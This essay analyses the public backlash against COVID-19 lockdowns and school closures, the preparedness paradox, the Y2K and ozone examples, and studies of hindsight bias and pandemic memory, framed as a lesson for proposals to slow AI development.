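# Backlash against COVID-19 precautions judged excessive after the fact, and what it implies for slowing AI

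## The precautions, and what it means to call them excessive

In the spring of 2020, governments across the world responded to COVID-19 by telling people to stay at home and by closing schools. By early April, some 3.9 billion people, half of humanity, were living under some form of quarantine, according to critics of the response writing in Boston Review. Many people now think that governments went too far, and that judgement has fed a political backlash against health agencies, experts and emergency powers. In the debate over whether to pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence, some people now warn of a similar backlash. They argue that people would feel the burdens of a slowdown but would not see any disaster it prevented, so even a successful slowdown might end in the same resentment.

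How far the comparison holds depends on what governments actually did, and on what people mean when they call it excessive.

### What governments did, and for how long

A lockdown, in the strict sense, is a legal order to stay at home or to close most businesses and gatherings. Milder limits, such as the 10 p.m. closing time for English pubs from late September 2020, are restrictions. In everyday use, "lockdown" has a looser meaning. Tatlow, Cameron-Blake and colleagues chose not to define it in *Variation in the response to COVID-19 across the four nations* (2021), their comparison of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A school closure is the end of in-person teaching for most pupils, whether or not remote lessons replace it. During closures, English schools stayed open to vulnerable children and the children of essential workers.

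The fullest record of the measures is the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 1,500 volunteers searched government websites and news reports and coded the policies of 185 countries for every day from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022. They coded schools on a scale where 0 meant open much as before, 1 meant open with significant safety rules, 2 meant that some levels of schooling had closed while others kept some in-person teaching, and 3 meant that no pupils at any level attended in person.

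The tracker's Stringency Index is the average of nine such indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. To score an indicator, the Oxford team took the policy's level on that indicator's scale, subtracted half a point if the policy covered only part of the territory, and divided by the top of the scale. A country that had closed some levels of schooling in some regions would get (2 − 0.5) ÷ 3, or 50 out of 100, for schools. The UK's index rose from 22 to 79 in the week to 24 March 2020. The index measures only how strict policies were. Tatlow and colleagues warn against reading it as a verdict on whether a policy was appropriate or worked, so even a very high score can't show that a government went too far.

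China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and on 9 March Italy became the first Western democracy to lock down nationwide. Much of the rich world followed within about two weeks, though the measures varied.

In the United States, the decision fell to the states. According to the critics in Boston Review, 43 governors issued stay-at-home orders within three weeks of 19 March, and by 25 March every public school had stopped teaching in person, which sent 50.8 million pupils home. The orders lasted 73 days on average under Democratic governors and 28 under Republican ones. Public schools in the South, the Great Plains and the Mountain West had mostly returned to in-person teaching by the autumn of 2020, while most of those on the West Coast stayed closed for more than a year, until April 2021.

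England had three national lockdowns. The first began on 23 March 2020, and its stay-at-home order ended on 13 May. The second ran from 5 November to 2 December. The third began on 5 January 2021, and its stay-at-home order ended on 29 March. Tatlow and colleagues count 92 days under stay-at-home orders in 2020. Schools closed on 23 March 2020, reopened to three primary year groups on 1 June and to everyone else in September, then closed again from 5 January to 8 March 2021.

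New Zealand announced its first lockdown on 23 March 2020, as confirmed cases passed 100. Schools and non-essential businesses were to close at once, with a full lockdown 48 hours later, according to the McGuinness Institute's *COVID-19 Nation Dates* (2023). The lockdown ended in May. The government was trying to eliminate the virus, and for a long time it succeeded. When the more contagious Delta variant arrived, a new national lockdown began at 11:59 p.m. on 17 August 2021, according to Long et al. in *Reactions and Attitudes Towards the August 2021 Snap Lockdown*. Gabel (2026) reported in *Covid-19 inquiry* that it lasted 107 days in Auckland, the largest city.

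Germany's federal and state governments closed most shops and restaurants in the spring of 2020 and again the following winter. From 23 April 2021 they tied schooling to local infection rates. Half of each class had to learn from home when an area had more than 100 new cases a week per 100,000 inhabitants, and all pupils did after three days above 165. Sweden had restrictions and closed some schools, but it never ordered its population to stay at home, so both sides of the argument treat it as the country without a lockdown.

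The OECD's *The State of Global Education* (2021) provides the easiest comparison of school closures across countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked governments how many teaching days their schools had missed between 1 January 2020 and 20 May 2021, excluding weekends and holidays.

| | Primary: days fully closed | Primary: days partly open | Upper secondary: days fully closed | Upper secondary: days partly open |
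|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 78 | 38 | 88 | 28 |
| Germany | 64 | 118 | 83 | 103 |
| Sweden | 0 | 0 | 79 | 43 |
| New Zealand | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| OECD average | 78 | 49 | 101 | 57 |

The OECD had no figures for the United States, and its count stops before Auckland's long lockdown. Sweden kept its younger children in class throughout but shut its upper secondary schools for almost as long as Germany did. English primary schools were fully closed for longer than German ones, but counting partly open days as well, German primary pupils had 182 disrupted days against 116 in England. Worldwide, schools had been fully closed for an average of 18 weeks by September 2021, or 34 weeks including partial closures, according to figures from UNESCO, the UN's education agency, in Global Issues' *77 million children have spent 18 months out of class* (2021).

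### Judging a decision against what did not happen

Calling a precaution excessive means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the government had decided differently. Researchers can only estimate the counterfactual because nobody can observe it.

The most common measure of the pandemic's harm is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Unlike official COVID-19 counts, it doesn't depend on how much a country tested or which deaths it attributed to the virus. (In the UK, testing was not widespread until April 2020.) But the baseline for excess deaths is a world without the virus. Judging lockdowns requires knowing how many people would have died with the virus but without lockdowns, which death records can't show. Excess deaths also combine deaths from the disease with any caused by the precautions, for example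 through missed diagnoses. So people still dispute how many deaths lockdowns averted and whether closing schools did more good than harm.

Whether a precaution counts as excessive also depends on what information is used to judge it. An ex ante judgement asks whether a decision was reasonable given what people knew when they made it. An ex post judgement uses everything learned since. A decision can pass either test and fail the other. New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned wrote in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), "What appears obvious in hindsight was often far from clear at the time."

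Judging governments by what they knew at the time does not excuse them as easily as it may seem to. In March 2020, a minister could have cited respectable advice for acting or for holding back. The critics in Boston Review recall that the World Health Organization had only months earlier rated the evidence for nearly all measures of this kind as "very low". But modellers at Imperial College London forecast in mid-March that without such measures COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people in the UK and 2.2 million in the United States by August. The ex ante test also gets harder to pass as time goes on. A government that renewed its measures in late 2021 had vaccines and a year and a half of data, and could no longer claim ignorance.

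### Four complaints that share a word

"Excessive" can stand for at least four complaints, each with its own counterfactual.

The bluntest charge is that the government should never have imposed the measure. Some places in 2020 banned even solitary walks in parks or along beaches, though it is hard to see how someone walking alone would infect anyone. Other critics make the same charge against entire lockdowns. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, rejected it for the lockdown order of 23 March 2020. In both cases, critics are comparing the measure with having no such measure.

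Other people accept the measure but object to its length. *Final Covid verdict* (1News, 2026) reports that Auckland's lockdown of late 2021 ran six days longer than the country's Director-General of Health had recommended. A former COVID-19 minister has said that it "went on too long", according to *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government's response slow, but balanced* (Hunt, 2026). By the official advice, six of the 107 days were excessive, so someone could object strongly to the lockdown's length and still think the other 101 days justified.

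Another view is that a lockdown was avoidable because the government had done too little beforehand. On 16 March 2020 the UK announced restrictions that stopped short of a stay-at-home order. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said in a statement on its *Module 2 Report* that if those restrictions had come sooner, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown a week later might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. In conversation this can sound just like the claim that the government should never have locked down, since on both views the country could have done without a lockdown. But people who hold the first view want governments to act earlier next time, while people who hold the second want them to hold back. A poll that asks only whether the lockdown was a mistake will count the two groups together.

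The remaining complaint is that the measure worked but did more harm than good. A parent in California might accept that keeping schools closed until April 2021 prevented some infections, and still think that the children lost too much as a result. This is the hardest of the four complaints to settle, because it requires weighing deaths, lessons, wages and liberty against one another, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the weights. It is also easy to overstate. *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (Beehive.govt.nz, 2026), a release from New Zealand's present government, draws attention to a former minister's concession that by the end of 2021 the benefits of the measures did not emphatically outweigh their costs. The release comes from the former minister's political opponents, and even so, the concession it reports describes a close balance rather than net harm.

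### Three explanations of the backlash

The simplest explanation is that the public is right: the precautions did more harm than good, and people recognized this as the harm emerged. The critics in Boston Review lean toward this view, arguing that officials never properly weighed the harm of closing schools, businesses and places of worship, especially to people who were already badly off. If they are right, resentment should be strongest where the measures lasted longest and among those who lost most by them, such as parents of school-age children.

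Another possibility is that success hid the danger. The preparedness paradox is the mistaken inference that a threat was overblown because effective action kept the harm small. *The COVID-19 Revisionists Are Twisting the Record*, a defence of the precautions in the American political magazine The Bulwark, argues that vaccines and milder variants have made the disease much less frightening, so people forget that the first wave was terrifying for good reason. Only the vaccines fit the paradox, because a virus that turns milder by itself makes the old fear look foolish without anyone having acted effectively. If this explanation is correct, people should be readiest to dismiss the threat where the fewest died, in New Zealand more than in New York. This explanation should also worry advocates of slowing AI the most, because it would lead people to dismiss a wise precaution as readily as a foolish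 one.

Alternatively, political identity may explain most of the backlash, with people taking their view of the precautions from their party and later remembering the pandemic to match. American governors had split along party lines within months, and The Bulwark attributes the later turn against lockdowns almost entirely to Republicans. But Republican and Democratic states also had different rules for much of the pandemic, so a gap between their voters might reflect experience as much as party loyalty. Comparing supporters of different parties who lived under the same measures in the same town would help separate the two. An equally strong backlash in countries where the main parties had agreed on the response would count against political identity as the main explanation.

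## Theory: why averted harm can look like a false alarm

A precaution that works can make the original threat look exaggerated, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. Experts warn of a threat, and the government responds with a precaution that disrupts people's lives immediately, such as closing shops or keeping children home. If the precaution works, little harm follows. People may then compare the disruption they remember with the harm they saw and conclude that the threat was never large. They leave out the harm that would have happened without the precaution, because nobody saw it. This can lead them to demand an early end to the precaution or to resist the next one.

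People are more likely to mistake averted harm for a false alarm with infectious disease than with most threats, and *Mechanics of pandemics* explains why. If a disease sends many of its victims to hospital and hospitals have few beds, the beds fill up while only a tiny share of the population is ill. To protect its hospitals, a government has to keep infections below that level, where most people don't know anyone who is sick. People correctly notice that the disease is rare around them, but nothing in their own lives shows them that the restrictions are keeping it rare. According to *How social learning shapes the efficacy of preventative health behaviors*, the more a measure slows an epidemic, the more the public wants to relax it before the threat has passed. So the mistake can do damage within weeks, well before the next pandemic.

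It is also a narrow mistake. Someone can think that closing the parks was pointless, or that lockdowns cost too much, without making it.

### A borrowed name

Newspapers and scientists often call this the prevention paradox, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced that name in 1981 for a different pattern. As *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* explains, he used it for conditions in which most cases arise among the many people at low or moderate risk, and only a minority among the few at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and therefore 51% of the babies with the condition. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but only 13% of the affected babies.

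The paradox follows from that arithmetic, because to prevent most cases, a health service has to ask a great many people to do something that will personally benefit hardly any of them. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that public support for such measures may be weak as a result. In the popular version of the paradox, people draw a false conclusion about the past, but Rose's version involves no misjudgment. For example, a driver who thinks that a seat belt will probably never save their life is right.

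Rose did remark that preventive medicine wins few grateful patients because its successes are non-events, but he didn't give that observation the name. Others have called it the "paradox of success", for example in *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of a 2013 polio vaccination campaign in Israel. A public health physician in that study complained that people who eradicate a disease are shooting themselves in the leg, because it then becomes very hard to persuade anyone to get vaccinated.

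The popular sense of "prevention paradox" reached a large audience in the spring of 2020. On 26 April, The Guardian published *Christian Drosten* (Spinney, 2020), an interview with the German government's best-known adviser on coronaviruses. Drosten said Germans could see that their hospitals were coping and didn't understand why their shops had to shut, because they weren't looking at New York or Spain. "This is the prevention paradox," he said, in the text carried by CodeBlue, "and for many Germans I'm the evil guy". He also disclosed that he was getting death threats, and DW's *World's top scientists facing fame, scorn* reports that this made headlines across Germany. That publicity probably helped spread the phrase, though it's hard to say who first used it in this sense.

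Journal articles soon used the new meaning and attached Rose's name to it. An article on rethinking health policy, *COVID-19*, observed that people undervalue or resent the hidden benefits of prevention, and called this "a modern-day example of Rose's prevention paradox". Specialists in prevention still use the phrase in its original sense, so readers have to work out which meaning a writer intends.

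### The prophet's paradox

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this problem the prophet's paradox. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*, he writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but Tabarrok suggests he would have received little credit for steering around it.

A politician who understands this has little reason to prevent disasters. Prevention costs money and is unpopular now, and voters won't thank anyone for an outbreak that never comes. If a politician waits and then leads a vigorous rescue, voters at least see them doing something. As Tabarrok puts it, "politicians are paid to deal with emergencies not to avoid them". He thinks this attitude also shaped official planning, and cites the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's finding that British planners concentrated on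 coping with the impact of a disease instead of stopping its spread.

American spending fits the argument. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025), which takes some of its figures from Tabarrok's research, reports that when COVID-19 arrived, the national stockpile held about 35 million N95 masks, roughly 1% of what health workers and first responders would need, and much of the stockpile was rotting. Researchers had estimated that it would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion to develop at least one vaccine candidate, up to small early trials, for each of the 11 viruses that most worried the World Health Organization. During the pandemic, the US government spent about $60 billion on special programmes to pay airline staff.

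These figures don't isolate the paradox's effect, though. Tabarrok attributes the airline money partly to lobbying. In his paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), he blames the poor response on short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame. A government could neglect its mask stockpile for any of those reasons, even if voters gave full credit for disasters averted.

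### What a quiet outcome should teach

How far should people change their minds when a predicted disaster doesn't happen? Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, it does harm 90% of the time when nobody acts and 10% of the time when the government takes an effective measure. A false threat does no harm. The government takes the measure, and no harm follows.

Suppose 50 of 100 warnings like this are real, and an effective measure prevents harm in 45 of those 50 cases. All 50 false threats also end quietly, so 45 of the 95 quiet outcomes, or 47%, come from real threats. An observer who allows for the measure should therefore lower their estimate that the threat was real only slightly from the initial 50%. When a measure works well, things will probably stay quiet whether or not the threat was real, so a quiet outcome is almost no evidence either way.

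An observer who forgets about the measure expects a real threat to pass quietly only 10% of the time. That gives 5 quiet outcomes from real threats and 50 from false ones, so this observer puts the chance that the threat was real at 5 ÷ 55, or 9%. Another observer remembers the measure but thinks it was equally likely to be effective or useless. This observer expects a real threat to pass quietly half the time (the average of 90% and 10%), so the chance becomes 25 ÷ 75, or 33%.

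| What the observer assumes about the measure | Chance that a real threat passes quietly | Quiet outcomes from real threats | Quiet outcomes from false threats | Chance that the threat was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was effective | 90% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| It might be effective or useless, at even odds | 50% | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| It made no difference, or the observer ignores it | 10% | 5 | 50 | 9% |

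In general, if q is the chance that a real threat passes quietly, the chance that the threat was real is q ÷ (q + 1). The observers started from the same belief about the threat and saw the same outcome, so they differ only in q, which depends on what they think the measure did.

This is why disputes about a threat are often disputes about whether the measure worked. Two people can agree on everything scientists knew in advance about a virus and still arrive at 47% and 9%. More facts about the virus won't bring their estimates together unless those facts bear on whether the measure worked. The bottom row of the table, at 9%, includes both people who have forgotten the precaution and people who have thought hard about it and decided it was useless. Only experiments or careful questioning could tell them apart, so an estimate of 9% doesn't by itself show that a critic is biased. The observer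 at 33% is reasoning correctly from honest doubt about the measure.

The measure reduces the number of the 100 warnings that end in harm from 45 to 5, preventing 40 disasters. But 55 of the warnings would have ended without harm anyway. So even when a precaution works this well, people who say "we did all that for nothing" after a quiet outcome will be right more often than not. Whether the precaution was worth taking, given what was known beforehand, is a separate question that depends on whether preventing 40 disasters justifies the burden of taking it 100 times.

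### "It would have been worse"

Critics of the precautions can fairly reply that officials can use the paradox to excuse any overreaction. An official who closed the beaches can point to the lack of outbreaks there as proof that the closure worked. If outbreaks happen anyway, the official can say that there would have been more without it. No outcome in that one place could prove the official wrong. The same defence works equally well for wise and foolish measures, so it is no evidence that a measure was wise.

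Observers can get around this problem by looking at comparable places that did less. Suppose a second country faced the same threat and did nothing. If it suffers harm, every observer in the table should be 100% sure the threat was real, because false threats hurt nobody. The observer who gave the measure a 50% chance of being effective should raise that to 90%. But if the second country also escapes harm, even the observer who fully trusts the measure should lower their estimate that the threat was real from 47% to 8%, since a real threat would have spared an unprotected country only one time in ten.

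That calculation assumes that the two countries were equally exposed and that luck in one was unrelated to luck in the other. Real comparisons never meet these assumptions exactly, and most disputes about them are over whether the places were comparable.

### The Year 2000 bug

The Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, nearly provided such a comparison. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the year as 1900 and fail. Organisations spent about $100 billion on repairs in the United States. Worldwide estimates range from around $300 billion, the figure in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion.

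Some countries did much less, and officials publicly predicted that they would suffer for it. In September 1999 a US Senate committee warned of possible breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. The economist John Quiggin recounts in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and that Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A semi-official British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong in any of these countries when the date changed. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened with few or no problems.

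Quiggin was not a neutral judge, since he had argued in the Australian press in 1999 that most of the spending was a waste. But he and the other sceptics had stated their view before the date, which makes the result more convincing than an explanation given afterwards. He also points out that consultants at the Gartner Group had expected about a third of the failures to come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000, but no critical system was reported to have failed in that period.

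The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), judged the American repair effort justified but admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had known little about how much other countries depended on computers, and had underestimated how much those countries repaired in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and backup plans had worked better than expected. Late starters could also use American tools and experience. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* called a popular figure of £1.6 million for Italian government spending misleading because it covered only the running costs of co-ordination.

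If those answers are right, the lightly prepared countries weren't really unprepared, and the comparison is weaker evidence. Quiggin replies that Italy was a rich country full of computers, and that if it could get by on other people's work, Australia might have done the same. The most damaging evidence against the scare comes from the defenders' side. Forecasters first expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machines to fail. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

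So the comparison is strong evidence that the predicted collapse would not have happened and that much of the spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the bug was imaginary. Quiggin accepts that the work prevented some fairly minor problems and that a few critical systems needed a vigorous effort. For most other systems, he would have fixed faults as they appeared. People still disagree about this, and in *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind, partly because no government ever seriously evaluated the programme.

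The Y2K episode also complicates Tabarrok's account of incentives. Quiggin points out that a manager who argued against the repairs risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while a manager who overspent was safe, because the absence of problems "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program". Tabarrok expects the invisibility of averted harm to encourage too little precaution, but in this case it encouraged too much. Both can be right, because the effect depends on who notices the burden of the precautions. Y2K repairs came out of computing budgets that most people never saw, and there was little backlash even though many of them later regarded Y2K as a false alarm. Lockdowns and school closures, by contrast, affected nearly every household.

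### The ozone layer

Tabarrok's own example, by contrast, is the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer. A critic of his paper had cited them as predicting a disaster that never happened. Tabarrok replied on Marginal Revolution that one reason it didn't happen was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments cut the use of chemicals that destroy ozone.

Comparing countries cannot show what the Montreal Protocol prevented, because they all share one ozone layer. But scientists could measure the ozone and the chemicals, and they understood the reactions that linked them. They had also reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985, before governments signed the treaty. Its defenders can point to damage that had already begun and to a known way of stopping it. Defenders of the Y2K programme had mostly forecasts, and the early measurements counted against those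 forecasts.

Monitoring can even reverse the paradox by making a danger more visible to the people who prevent it. Kind (2025), in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, imagines one civilization that watches for asteroids and deflects them, and another that does neither. Each deflected asteroid reminds the first civilization of the danger, while the second sees nothing until an asteroid hits. On this view, the paradox should be strongest where an averted disaster leaves no trace, and weaker where someone has recorded the near miss.

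### Where COVID-19 fits

The pure paradox applies only when the remaining harm is small enough to overlook. COVID-19 killed millions of people despite the precautions, including more than a million in the United States, and people in New York in April 2020 could see the harm for themselves.

Germany that same month fits much better. It had recorded 5,976 deaths against 54,877 in the United States, according to Business Insider, less than half the American rate per head. Protesters were already on the streets of Berlin. In late May, The Local's *Why Germany's coronavirus 'guru' is being targeted by lockdown critics* (2020) reported that a "noisy minority" had made Drosten a hate figure, although many people credited the measures he had advised on with bringing the outbreak under control. But Business Insider says people largely attributed the low toll to early and extensive testing. If that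 is right, a German shopkeeper could accept that the virus was dangerous and that the country's response had worked, yet doubt that closing the shop had contributed much.

A few other places had a similar window. New Zealand kept the virus out for long periods, and the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The Preparedness-Response Paradox of the COVID-19 pandemic* names the Czech Republic and Estonia as countries that did surprisingly well in the first months of 2020. The Czech window lasted only until the following winter, when the country had some of the worst death rates in Europe.

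The same arithmetic predicts a different complaint where many people died. In the worked example, harm happens only if the threat was real, so an observer who sees harm has reason to doubt the measure rather than the threat. An observer who had given the measure even odds of being effective should now put the chance at 10%, because harm is nine times as likely under a useless measure as under an effective one. A pandemic is less simple, since a measure can halve the death toll and still leave it enormous. But people who lived through a deadly wave under lockdown have more reason to say that lockdowns failed than that the virus was harmless.

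Others conclude from the same toll that the government did too little. *Public Health Policy as Public Choice Failure* argues that American officials put appeasing a pandemic-weary public ahead of measures that would have served it better in the long run. Only comparisons between places can show which side is right, and researchers still disagree about those comparisons.

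## Experiments on how people judge precautions afterwards

People who dismiss a threat after a quiet outcome may have forgotten the precaution or judged it useless. Psychologists can test which by controlling what people know. Since the 1970s they have studied how learning the outcome of a decision changes people's view of it. During the pandemic, some researchers also questioned the same people twice to compare what they remembered thinking with what they had said at the time. This work provides good evidence that people judge past decisions unfairly, but much weaker evidence that they do so in the way the preparedness paradox describes.

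### Knowing how things turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested for it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students at two Israeli universities read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some read only the account, while others also read a sentence stating the outcome. Fischhoff varied the stated outcome, so most of these students got a false one.

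Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57%. The Gurkhas' chances rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who had read an outcome rated it likelier than students who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

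Fischhoff concedes that some of this could be reasonable learning, because the result of a war is evidence about how such wars tend to go. So in a second experiment, 80 students read the ending and then tried to answer as if they had not. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, students overestimated what other people had known. If this applies to COVID-19, someone who tries in good faith to judge a minister by what was known in March 2020 will probably still be influenced by what was learned later.

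FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. The successful study had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Both failed studies also looked at depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent of each other.

*Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* (Herz, Kistler and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys of Americans on an online job platform. The first, on 15 March 2020, when the United States had recorded 68 deaths, asked how strict the rules on travel and gatherings should be. A month later, after more than 28,000 deaths, 805 of the respondents took the second survey, which paid them 25 cents for each of four earlier answers they recalled correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their original answers had averaged 0.61. On average,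 they now thought 0.76 would have been right and remembered having answered 0.70.

At that point, hindsight bias worked in the opposite direction to the later backlash. People wrongly believed they had wanted tougher rules all along, which would make a government look too slow. Because the bias shifts people's memories towards their current views, it could also lead someone who has since turned against lockdowns to "remember" opposing them from the start, though Herz and colleagues did not test that.

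The researchers tested whether the bias affects trust. A randomly chosen group stated their current view before recalling their old one, which made their memory errors 36% larger. Their trust in the federal government also fell by 0.14 standard deviations more than the other group's. The trust result is fragile. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time by one statistical test and about 10% by another. The researchers were in a hurry to start and did not register their analysis in advance.

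Outcome bias is a separate mistake, the tendency to judge a decision's quality by how things turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 American undergraduates to rate decisions in 15 medical cases from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation that would raise a man's life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

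This finding came from only twenty students, but it has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their plans in advance and gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Nobody rated the decision without seeing an ending, so the experiment can't show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

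Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision higher when the patient lived. Most people apparently think it is fair to judge a decision by its results. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the person judging doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Voters seldom have the information ministers had, so they have some reason to judge ministers by results.

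Outcome bias and the preparedness paradox can have opposite effects. If people judge by the death toll, outcome bias should make a government that kept deaths low look wise, whereas the paradox should make it look alarmist. Outcome bias would contribute to a backlash against a successful precaution only if people judged it by a different outcome, such as a child falling behind at school.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests why a successful precaution might still not get credit. Participants evaluating monetary gambles judged a choice more favorably when they could see that the rejected option had turned out badly. When a country closes its schools, people can't see what would have happened if the schools had stayed open.

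### Near misses

People can also become less careful after escaping harm by luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, called such escapes a missed opportunity for learning. Studying hurricanes and floods, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) later found that people who knew of earlier near misses saw less risk in the next storm and did less to protect themselves. Professional risk experts showed the same pattern as the general public, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

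*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier 2015) quotes a follow-up by the same three researchers, which found that people take more risks when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and become more careful when they think of it as a disaster that almost happened. Drosten made a similar point in April 2020 when he complained that Germans were not looking at New York or Spain, which showed what Germany had come close to.

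The effect is less clear outside the laboratory. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina instead. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no evidence that this false alarm made people less willing to evacuate for the second, Fran.

Near misses are also an imperfect model for lockdowns. In these studies, people escape harm through luck and wrongly conclude that the danger was small, whereas in the preparedness paradox they escape because of something they did and overlook its effect. Someone could easily underestimate the role of luck and still recognize how much a burdensome, memorable precaution helped.

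### How people misremember the pandemic

*Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, Nature, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on memories of COVID-19. In three of its four studies, people who had answered surveys about their fears, habits and trust during the pandemic were later asked to recall their answers.

| Study | Participants | Original answers | Follow-up | What the researchers tested |
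|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,644 Germans | Summer 2020 or winter 2020/21 | Late 2022 | Size and direction of memory errors |
| 2 | 3,105 Germans and Austrians | December 2021 | January 2023 | A warning about biased memory, or a €100 lottery |
| 3 | 906 vaccinated Germans | May to October 2021 | July 2023 | A €25 prize for accurate recall |
| 4 | 5,121 people in ten countries | None (a 2020 survey of other people served as the benchmark) | March and April 2023 | Guesses about other people's views in 2020 |

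Vaccinated and unvaccinated people misremembered in opposite directions. In the first study, vaccinated people remembered rating their chance of infection at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, but they had said 3.68. The error was larger among those who identified strongly with being vaccinated, for example by saying they were proud of it. Among unvaccinated people, those who identified strongly with that choice remembered a lower chance of infection. People's memories of this risk reflected what they thought in 2022, and their original answers had no significant influence.

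The second study found the same split. Vaccinated people exaggerated how dangerous they had thought the virus was and how carefully they had avoided other people. Unvaccinated people remembered trusting the government and scientists less than they had at the time. So a person who now says they never believed them may be sincerely misremembering.

Neither the warning nor the lottery significantly improved people's memories. The larger prize in the third study reduced the overestimate of infection risk from about 1.6 points to 1.2. People offered that prize also remembered finding the measures less exaggerated, by 0.42 points. If the prize made people more accurate, then some of the doubts that vaccinated people remember having in 2021 came later.

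Sprengholz and colleagues take the effect of the prize as a sign that people are motivated to misremember. As a check, they also asked participants what time of day they had taken the 2021 survey, which nobody has a reason to distort. The prize did not significantly improve those answers. But this contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the prize strengthened the link between the original answers and the memories by about as much for the time of day (0.09) as for the six pandemic questions combined (0.08). Only the pandemic result was statistically significant, but it rests on about six times as many answers. The prize did reduce the one-sidedness of the pandemic answers by more, which fits motivated misremembering better. Some of the improvement may have come from people trying harder.

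These results complicate The Bulwark's argument that people have forgotten how frightening the first wave was. Vaccinated people, who are the majority, remembered their risk of infection as higher than they had judged it at the time. The fourth study gives the argument more support. In eight of the ten countries, most participants underestimated the share of people in their country who had said in spring 2020 that catching COVID-19 could be serious. In the United Kingdom, 97% did. But participants were guessing about strangers, and in every country most of them also overestimated how many people had expected to catch the disease.

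The fourth study also asked about punishment. The share who thought politicians should be punished for their handling of the pandemic ranged from 19% in Sweden to 49% in Mexico. For scientists who had advised the government, the range was 12% in Sweden to 27% in Italy. People wanted punishment more if they thought the measures had been a pretext for restricting liberty or had mostly not worked. This relationship was strong in Germany for politicians (a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and in the United States for scientists (−0.77). It was weakest in Mexico, at −0.32 for politicians and −0.47 for scientists.

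The connection between faulty memory and the wish to punish is less direct. In the first three studies, people with more one-sided memories gave more extreme ratings of the measures, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.36. In the fourth, people who rated the measures worse had a stronger wish to punish. These are correlations, so anger about the measures could have distorted people's memories, or the distortion could have contributed to the anger.

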